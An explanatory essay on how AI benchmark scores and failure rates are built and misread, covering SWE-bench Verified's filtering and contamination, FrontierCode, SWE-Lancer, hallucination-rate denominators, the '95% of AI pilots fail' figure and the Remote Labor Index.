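Test builders have a good reason to select hard tasks: tasks that every model passes add to the cost of running a test without showing how models differ. Leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU when Phan and colleagues were writing, which left little room to measure further progress.

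A benchmark builder can need far fewer tasks to tell two models apart if all the tasks are hard. Suppose a new model passes 30% of the hard tasks in the earlier pool instead of 10%, and still passes 90% of the easy ones. Its score on the mixed pool rises from 66% to 72%. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 6.5 points, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. With 100 hard tasks, the gap is 20 points, more than three and a half times its standard error. The builder would need nearly 1,600 tasks from the mixed pool to separate the models as clearly. This is a strong argument for using only hard tasks when experts must write and check each one.

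The argument supports using the scores to compare models and track progress, but not reading 10% or 30% as a success rate on ordinary work, since the builder has deliberately removed most of that work. Comparisons also need some care, because models used for screening start at a disadvantage and a ranking on one hard test may not hold on another. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trailed it by eight on Humanity's Last Exam. One solution is to combine many tests into an index, as Epoch AI's *AI in math* does. Its scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 are unlikely to be mistaken for percentages of human work.

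A pool can also be too hard to rank models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom had chosen them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, so the test can't yet rank those four. But Astra's 3% represents two problems that no one was known to have solved. The test's name and description make clear that the score is a percentage of open problems, so few readers would take it for a poor grade in mathematics.

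As people and machines publish solutions to these problems, later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI therefore proposes to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. The easiest problems will probably be solved first, so the remaining set should become harder over time. A new model could then score lower on the remaining problems than an older one did on all 68, even if the new model is better at mathematics. Epoch AI's plan avoids this misleading comparison by testing both models on the same remaining problems.

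## Software engineering measured on a few code repositories

Removing tasks from a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. In August 2024, OpenAI cut SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, down to tasks that reviewers considered fair. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one, SWE-bench Verified. The model and its scaffold stayed the same, so this is close to a controlled test of how the choice of tasks affects scores.

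### How bug reports became tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects, each with its code in a repository on GitHub. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and developers respond with proposed code changes, called pull requests. A model gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem.

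The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests. They kept accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. In total, 2,294 pull requests, about 2.5%, met all the conditions. A model solves a task if its code passes these tests and doesn't break anything that worked before. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

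This method yields thousands of tasks without anyone having to write them. However, the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and a different fix can be just as good. In one task, the issue says that a setting called `copy` has no effect. A model that makes the setting work will fail, because the tests require a warning that the setting is out of use, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

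### Removing two-thirds of the tasks

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious problem. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It kept 500 of the roughly 540 left, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

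OpenAI acknowledged that this filter was probably too strict, and its own figures support that. If GPT-4o passed 33.2% of the sound tasks but only 16% overall, it must have passed about 8% of the removed ones:

$$0.317 \times 33.2\% + 0.683 \times 8\% \approx 16\%$$

If GPT-4o could never pass a truly broken task, and passed the sound tasks among those OpenAI removed as often as the tasks it kept, then about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound. This estimate is rough, but it shows that some of the removed tasks were possible to solve.

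### Telling broken tasks from hard ones

A model's failure on a broken task reveals nothing about its ability. If a share $b$ of the pool is broken and the model passes a share $p$ of the sound tasks, its published rate is

$$R = (1-b)\,p$$

Removing the broken tasks raises the rate to $p$, which is what the test was meant to measure. But the result overstates the model's ability if hard tasks are removed too, because failures on those are real.

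Removing tasks from a benchmark can double a score. Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and meant to be less daunting for early systems. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% on the full SWE-bench and 2.67% on Lite, although it solved only eight tasks on Lite.

Comparing success rates within each difficulty level helps tell the two apart. In this invented example, the original pool has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, and half of each kind are broken.

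| Pool | Short tasks passed | Long tasks passed | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17% |
| Without the broken tasks | 16 of 40 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 34% |
| Without the long tasks | 16 of 80 (20%) | None left | 20% |

Removing the broken tasks raises the success rate on both short and long tasks. Removing the long tasks raises the overall rate but leaves the rate on short tasks at 20%.

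OpenAI grouped tasks into difficulty levels by the reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer, then compared success rates within each level. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates rose within the levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain the most tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, the rates within each level appeared to stay the same, so its higher scores came from an easier mix of tasks.

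SWE-bench Verified is also somewhat easier than the original. Tasks under an hour make up 91% of it, compared with 77.8% before. This shift explains at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points of increase. Even if GPT-4o had failed every longer task in the original pool, it would have solved 16 / 0.778, or 20.6%, of the shorter ones. At the same rates, it would score 18.7% on a pool where 91% of tasks are under an hour. OpenAI also released more reliable testing software at the same time, which may explain some of the rise if the 16% came from the older software.

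The comparison by difficulty relies on rough time estimates. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the research group METR had engineers try four tasks that reviewers had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The comparison also can't show whether an unclear task is broken or just difficult. Brand and Denain point out that the screening removed some issues that a developer with more context might have solved. Dealing with vague requests is a normal part of programming, and removing them raises the success rate at every level of difficulty, just as removing broken tasks does.

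A more direct check would be to give a task to skilled developers who have not seen the original fix. The task is broken if their working solutions fail the tests, and hard if they succeed after a long day's work. If they succeed only after asking the person who reported the issue to clarify it, the task is unfair to a model that can't ask questions, but it still represents work that programmers do.

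Leaving out a few tasks sometimes hardly changes a model's score. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organisation leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out the 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved at least 11 of the 16 elsewhere, so this group was not much harder than the rest.

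### Tasks the models had already seen

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test it had helped create.

One reason was that the 2024 screening had missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Most of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which never appears in the description. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025.

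The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding faults that lower scores. Tasks whose tests accept bad code are more likely to be among those that models pass. Removing only the 82 flawed tasks would therefore correct for faults that lower scores but not for lenient tests that raise them.

The second reason was that the models' training data included some of the answers. SWE-bench uses public code, which AI companies also use for training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models on every task, and each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the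 parameter from a later version of the software. On tasks like this, a model that has memorized the fix can score higher than one that is better at programming but hasn't memorized it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories to measure how much this familiarity raises scores. They renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote some passages without changing what the code did. They also reworded the issues. GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and the scores of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell by 8.4 and 6.0 points.

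New names hurt performance the most, while rewording the issue made little difference. The models needed many more steps on the disguised code, and over 80% of the extra steps went to navigating it. This suggests that part of their advantage on the original test came from knowing where to look.

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of having leaked into training data. Their range of 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore combines results from two sets of tasks, and Gemini's drop might have been smaller on all 500.

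The disguise might lower scores simply by making code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but the model solved only 19 tasks, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Disguising the SWE-bench Verified tasks lowered its score by only 11.2 points, so the rest of the gap must come from harder tasks or from knowledge that the disguise didn't hide. Comparing old and new tasks can't separate these causes, which is why disguising the same tasks is useful.

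### FrontierCode and its nested pools

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a stricter alternative, FrontierCode, in June 2026. Developers wrote its tasks for 36 open-source projects that they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution must pass tests and also meet every other requirement that a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change, such as leaving unrelated code alone.

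FrontierCode's approach addresses both lenient marking and unfair tests. Lu and colleagues cite METR's finding that models with high scores on earlier benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers would not have accepted. They report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer marking errors than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere they use the 81% figure only for wrong solutions that pass.

Cognition published scores for three overlapping pools: all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively. These are not simple pass rates, because a solution that meets all the essential requirements earns a score based on its quality, and any other solution gets zero. Averages of such scores can still be split by group:

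$$\frac{150 \times 51.8 - 100 \times 34.3}{50} = 86.8$$

By this calculation, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. These figures are approximate because Cognition may have used a different reasoning setting for each pool. The launch announcement stressed the 13.4%, but it could have reported 87% on the easier tasks for the same model under the same marking rules.

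The gap between models also depends on which tasks are counted. Opus 4.8 scored 1.4 times as much as Kimi K2.6, an open-source model, on all 150 tasks, but 3.5 times as much on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they used models' scores, they selected the hardest 50 because models tended to fail them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more repositories and adds tasks such as fixing security flaws and making code run faster. The tasks require editing 67% more files on average, and there are 43% more essential requirements.

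| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

The same models scored lower on the new version because Cognition changed both the tasks and the marking. The drop can't be attributed to either change alone, whereas the change in scores on SWE-bench Verified largely could be. The ranking also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third of eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

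FrontierCode has some protection against memorised answers. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and in 80% of them the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Agents could still look for solutions online, so version 1.1 scores any such run as zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition says the additional repositories better reflect real coding work, and they probably do compared with the first version. But the company also set out to write demanding tasks that models would not quickly master. The 45.5% score applies to those tasks, which are harder than many of the jobs in a programmer's ordinary week.

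### SWE-Lancer: a million dollars of work from one company

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seems to measure much more than bug fixes in a dozen Python projects. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as over 1,400 freelance software engineering tasks from Upwork, for which the client paid a total of $1 million. Payments ranged from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

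Expensify, which makes software for managing business expenses, confirms that all 1,488 tasks came from jobs it posted on Upwork to hire freelancers for its open-source code. The benchmark therefore sampled from one company's job list, even though Upwork is a large marketplace.

In some tasks the model writes code, and engineers' tests check whether the software works as a user would expect. In others it acts as a manager choosing between freelancers' proposals, and it succeeds if it picks the same one as the manager Expensify had hired. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks, according to the AI Fire newsletter article *Can AI Earn $1M from Freelance Software Work?*. The manager tasks are easier to get right by luck, since a random choice would succeed 25% of the time if there were four proposals.

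The results look better when measured by money earned. AI Fire reports that Claude earned $208,000 of a possible $500,000, or about 42%, on SWE-Lancer Diamond, the part of the benchmark that OpenAI made public. On the full set, it earned just over 40% of the $1 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*.

The 42% is much closer to Claude's success rate on manager tasks than to its rate on coding. If price made no difference to success within each type of task, manager tasks would have to account for about 82% of the money. If their share was smaller, Claude must have done better on the more expensive tasks. The "$400,000 earned" includes money for choosing among other people's proposals as well as for programming.

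The name SWE-Lancer also refers to several sets of tasks. In July 2025 Miserendino and colleagues replaced the dataset with one that doesn't need an internet connection. The need for a connection had made scores vary between runs. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, part of a British government library of AI tests, has 463 tasks. Scores from different versions have different denominators.

### How much one codebase can show

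With 1,488 tasks, SWE-Lancer has little sampling error as a measure of work on Expensify's code. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error is 1.2 points. But someone interested in freelance programming in general also needs to know how much success varies between codebases. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a model's success rate across codebases, and let $a_r$ be the share of the benchmark's tasks that come from codebase $r$. If the codebases are a random selection, the standard error is approximately

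$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\tau^2 \sum_r a_r^2 + \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With one codebase, the sum is 1 and the first term is $\tau^2$, however many tasks there are. Nobody can estimate $\tau$ from SWE-Lancer, because that requires at least two codebases. If $\tau$ were ten points, the standard error would be about ten points instead of 1.2. Spreading the same number of tasks equally over ten codebases would reduce it to 3.4.

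SWE-bench Verified does better with its 12 repositories, but they are unevenly represented. Brand and Denain found that nearly half its tasks come from one project, Django, a toolkit for building websites, and over 80% come from five. With the same $\tau$, Django alone would contribute almost five points of standard error, whereas 12 equally represented repositories would contribute 2.9 in total. Jimenez and colleagues found that success rates do differ between repositories, and that the pattern was similar for all the models.

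Neither benchmark chose its codebases at random, so the formula measures only part of the uncertainty. Expensify's code is public, and its jobs suit freelancers who can join an established project. Many other clients want a small website built from scratch, or a repair to private code that has no tests. SWE-Lancer has no tasks from those clients, and adding more Expensify jobs would not change that.

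The benchmark can still show whether a new model handles Expensify's tasks better than an old one, or whether success falls as the price of a job rises for the same client and codebase. A company with a similar application could use the success rate on coding tasks as a rough first estimate, then test the model on a few dozen of its own past jobs.

SWE-Lancer is even weaker evidence about software development as an occupation. Its manager tasks include one kind of technical judgement that SWE-bench leaves out, but in every task, someone at Expensify had already decided what needed doing and advertised it as a separate job. Developers also have to work out what to build and how to design it, which SWE-Lancer doesn't measure.

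## Failure rates counted over only some of the cases

The benchmark scores discussed so far cover every task in a pool, but some published rates cover only the cases that meet a further condition, which readers can easily miss. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs GDPval-AA, reports a "hallucination rate" for language models, where a hallucination is a false answer that the model presents as fact. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm leaves out every question the model answered correctly and reports the share of wrong answers among the rest, so the rate doesn't mean that the model got 59% of all the questions wrong.

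### How the hallucination rate works

The rate comes from a test called AA-Omniscience, which checks whether models know facts and whether they admit it when they don't. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without web access, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An AI grader marks each response.

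Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the partially correct ones, $i$ the incorrect ones and $a$ the questions the model declined to answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Suppose two models each get the same 100 questions and give no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
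| Wrong | 24 | 32 |
| Declined | 16 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 32% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 24 of 84 (29%) | 32 of 52 (62%) |

Model A has a worse hallucination rate than Model B, although it gives fewer wrong answers and three times as many right ones. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer, and Model B more often declines in those cases. Model A is better on wrong answers as a share of all questions, which someone who plans to ask many questions can use to estimate how often a model will mislead them. It is also better on wrong answers as a share of answers given, which helps a user decide whether to trust an answer they already have.

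A reader who knows a model's accuracy can convert the published rate into a share of all questions:

$$\text{share of all questions answered wrongly} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

The table applies this to several models. The September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the late-October rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

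| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 77% or less | 50% | 11% or more |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 77% or less | 4% | 4% or less |
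| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | 77% or less | 59% | 13% or more |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

The limit of 77% comes from the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest accuracy, at 79%, 78% and 77%. Fable 5.2 also has a net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or 57% of the 21% it didn't get right.

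Fable 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, show the same reversal as models A and B. Fable 5.2 has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate but gives only about half as many wrong answers. Fable 5.2 took a newer version of the test, on which most models score lower, so the comparison probably doesn't favor it. Gemini 4 Argon does well on both measures. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it can't be wrong on more than 4% of all questions.

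These percentages apply to difficult questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. The models would probably give far fewer wrong answers to everyday questions.

### Why the firm leaves out correct answers

Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so a model can only gain by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this encourages AI companies to build models that attempt every question. If one model gets 60 questions right and declines 40, and another gets 60 right and answers 40 incorrectly, both have the same accuracy. Their hallucination rates are 0% and 100%, because that rate is counted over only the 40 questions each model didn't get right.

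The measure can show real improvement that barely appears in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest increase in accuracy. The conversion formula implies that the predecessor answered at least 34% of the questions wrongly, compared with 19% for Astra.

The hallucination rate is also useful when a test contains many easy questions, because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. If the firm removed 20 questions that model A had answered correctly, A's accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% and its wrong answers would rise from 24% to 30% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would still be 24 out of 40.

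This kind of failure rate depends on the harder questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Gemini 4 Argon's rate dropped from 15% to 4%. Removing easy questions can't explain the drop if Argon had answered them correctly, so the new and revised questions are a more likely cause.

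The rate can also get worse when a model learns more. Suppose model B learns the answers to 20 of the 48 questions it declined. It still gives 32 wrong answers, but the number of questions it doesn't get right falls from 80 to 60, so its rate rises from 40% to 53%. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%.

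Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. But the formula counts all wrong answers, including those where the model has learned something false and isn't guessing. Distinguishing guesses from learned errors would require some measure of the model's confidence.

The firm's main measure on the test is the net score, which counts all questions and subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so models aren't ranked by hallucination rate alone. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had almost equal net scores in September, 43 and 42, because Astra's extra right answers roughly cancelled out its extra wrong ones. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon is clearly better, with 50 − 3 × 7.5 = 27.5 points against about 6 for Astra. If a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right answer does good,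 Astra leads by about 54 to 46.

Jackson and colleagues point out that, under the net score, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models in their first round. They suggest that a later version could use a smaller penalty for wrong answers.

### A different denominator for the same term

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses "hallucination rate" differently, to mean the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, another test of factual knowledge.

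| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (OpenAI's hallucination rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Rate by Artificial Analysis' formula | 33% | 99% |

Under both formulas, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lower failure rate, but switching formulas changes its rate by seven points and the other model's by 24. A reader who compared OpenAI's 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini with another model's 33% from Artificial Analysis' formula might see a difference where none exists, because gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate under that formula is also 33%.

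The gap can be much larger when the questions differ too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and later the same day gave 2%. Artificial Analysis put the model's rate at 51%. The denominator alone can't explain this difference, because counting over all questions would only reduce the 51% to about 19%.

### The report behind "95% of AI pilots fail"

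A widely quoted failure rate for AI in business has the opposite problem, because it covers all organisations but readers took it to cover only those that had tried the technology. In August 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5% of companies' AI pilot programmes, which are limited trials run before full adoption, achieve rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority stall.

The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada's article mentions 150 interviews, which is about three times the number in the report but close to its number of survey responses.

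Challapally and colleagues asked how far organisations had got with general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with AI tools for particular tasks, such as analysing contracts, that were either custom-built or bought from a vendor.

| Share of organisations that | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented them | 5% | 40% |

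The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row. Out of 100 organisations, 40 never investigated a task-specific tool, 40 investigated one but didn't run a pilot, 15 ran a pilot without success, and 5 succeeded. So 80 of the 95 organisations counted as failures never ran a pilot. Assuming that every successful organisation ran a pilot first, 5 of the 20 that ran pilots succeeded, or 25%.

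The hallucination rate and the 95% figure are easy to misread for the same reason. In both cases, the share of all cases is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{share of all cases} = \text{share that meets the condition} \times \text{rate among those that meet it}$$

Suppose model A fails to give a correct answer to 40% of questions, and 60% of those failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions. The model then answers 24% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis would publish the 60% figure, which a reader might mistake for the share of all questions answered wrongly. Readers made a similar mistake with task-specific AI tools. Challapally and colleagues reported that 20% of organizations piloted these tools and 5% put them into production, so 25% of the organizations that ran pilots reached production. Many readers took the 5% for the success rate among pilots.

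The 5% is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know how far successful task-specific AI had spread by mid-2025. The 25% is more useful to a company deciding whether to run a pilot, but the organisations that ran pilots may have had better prospects than those that considered a tool and rejected it.

### Organisations, pilots and tools

The 25% is a share of organisations, not pilots. Suppose the 20 organisations each ran five pilots, and only five organisations had a success, one each. Then 25% of organisations succeeded but only 5% of pilots did, and the headline's 95% failure rate would be right by coincidence. The interview questions included how many pilots each organisation had launched and how many it had deployed at scale, but Challapally and colleagues write that they lack precise data on the total number of projects, so we can't confirm a 95% failure rate for pilots from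 the funnel.

The report adds to the confusion by using the 5% to refer, in different places, to organisations, "integrated AI pilots", custom tools that reach production, and enterprises that use AI in their work at scale. Its summary also says that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", although the same page says chatbots make individual workers more productive.

The comparison between chatbots and task-specific tools also uses two different denominators. Challapally and colleagues give chatbots a success rate of about 83%, counting only organisations that ran a pilot, but give task-specific tools a 95% failure rate, counting all organisations. The rounded figures in their chart put the chatbot rate at 80%. Chatbots and task-specific tools have success rates of about 80% and 25% among organisations that ran pilots, and 40% and 5% among all organisations. Chatbots do much better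 either way, but comparing 83% with 5% exaggerates the difference.

### What counted as success

The definition of success also changes within the report. Under the funnel, Challapally and colleagues count a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they define success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and they looked at financial returns six months after the pilot. Estrada's "rapid revenue acceleration" is a narrower standard than either, because a tool can save time or cut costs without increasing sales.

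Six months may be too short to judge a pilot. Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so some of the pilots they counted as failures may have been on the way to success. A fairer count would put unfinished pilots in a separate category.

There were probably very few successes. If the funnel covers the 52 organisations that gave interviews, 5% is about three organisations, and the Wilson interval runs from 2% to 16%. Three successes among about ten organisations with pilots give an interval from 11% to 60%. The success rate among organisations with pilots is more relevant to a company planning one, but much less certain because it is based on fewer cases.

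Challapally and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the funnel figures "directionally accurate", note that sample sizes and definitions of success varied, and warn that a six-month window may understate success. They also accept that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from others, in either direction. These cautions are reasonable, but hard to reconcile with how confidently the summary states the 95% figure. The team also has an interest in its explanation. They blame the failures mainly on tools that don't learn or remember, and name NANDA among the technologies that will help vendors succeed.

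### Success rates and shares of deployments

Another result from the report has a similar flaw but has received less attention. Challapally and colleagues write that tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. They conclude that partnerships are twice as likely to succeed.

If these are success rates, at least a third of the projects reached deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% success rate for pilots unless deployment is a much easier standard to meet. The report's table suggests that the figures are instead shares of all deployments. It labels them "% of Deployments" and gives them as 66% and 33%. They add up to almost 100%, as shares of a single total should, though the success rates of two separate groups could also happen to do so.

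The difference matters because, according to the researchers, companies attempted far more internal projects than partnerships. Suppose they ran 100 pilots with partners and 200 on their own, and 20 of the partnerships and ten of the internal projects reached deployment. Partnerships would account for 67% of deployments, twice the share of internal projects, but they would be four times as likely to succeed, with a success rate of 20% compared with 5%.

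## From a freelance marketplace to an occupation or a sector

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the benchmark's 240 projects. The United Nations University (UNU) wrote in an article that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", and suggested mentioning the study to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. The article thus generalized from 240 freelance projects to all remote work, and used one round of tests to dismiss a five-year forecast. Nine months after the benchmark's release, the best score was 15.8%.

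Mazeika and colleagues' own wording encouraged this reading. Under their chart of results, they wrote that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond their capabilities". They acknowledged in their discussion of limitations that the index "does not represent several types of remote work", but a reader who looks only at the chart will miss this caveat.

### From 240 projects to a sector

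Getting from the index to a claim about a whole sector takes five steps, and each needs its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| From the 240 projects to all jobs on Upwork | The projects match Upwork's jobs in type and difficulty |
| From Upwork to all freelance work | Clients who hire freelancers elsewhere want similar work |
| From freelance work to all remote work | Employees' computer work resembles freelance projects |
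| From remote work to an occupation | The remote part of an occupation resembles the rest of it |
| From an occupation to a sector | The occupation resembles the others in the sector |

The projects match Upwork's jobs fairly well in working time, but the mix of work differs because the researchers recruited by category and left out most writing. A claim about all freelance work must also cover people who find clients through agencies or personal contacts. A translator who has worked for one publisher for ten years knows its house style, so the publisher no longer needs to explain it in a brief.

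Moving from remote work to an occupation removes some tasks from the population and adds others. A claim about architects has to leave out everyone else's remote work and include architects' site visits and meetings with builders. A sector combines many occupations. A hospital employs nurses, cooks and accountants, and accountants also work in nearly every other sector, so a success rate on accounting tasks doesn't describe any one sector.

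Coverage can shrink quickly as the score is applied to broader categories of work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or 36%. Suppose the kinds of job on Upwork made up half of all freelance work, and the kinds of work freelancers do made up a fifth of all remote work. The index could then represent 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3.6%, of remote work. Anyone who applies the score to all remote work needs real values in place of the invented half and fifth.

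### How freelance jobs differ from employment

Freelance projects are convenient for benchmarks because a client has already separated them from the rest of the business. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes Upwork as a spot market for short, usually remote projects with clear timelines or well-defined deliverables. Employees spend part of their time making work this clear, by finding out what a colleague needs, deciding what to do first and noticing when a request conflicts with an earlier decision. The index tests very little of this, because its briefs contain everything necessary and the agents can't ask questions.

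Brand and Burnham add that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the index are detached from a company's general policies, processes and strategy. A marketing employee making a product video may need to remember which claims the company's lawyers rejected last year, while a freelancer gets a brief that already leaves those claims out. An agent that can make the video from the brief might still make a serious mistake if it did the employee's job.

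Freelance work could nevertheless give an early sign of what will happen to employees. Upwork (2025) calls the freelance economy "a leading indicator for the broader labor market". The company benefits if businesses believe this, but academic researchers have made a similar argument about timing. In *Study* (2023), the WashU Olin business school's account of research on Upwork, the researcher Hui says he would expect new technology to affect the marketplace more immediately because it has little friction. A client can stop posting jobs without having to reorganise work or dismiss people, as an employer would.

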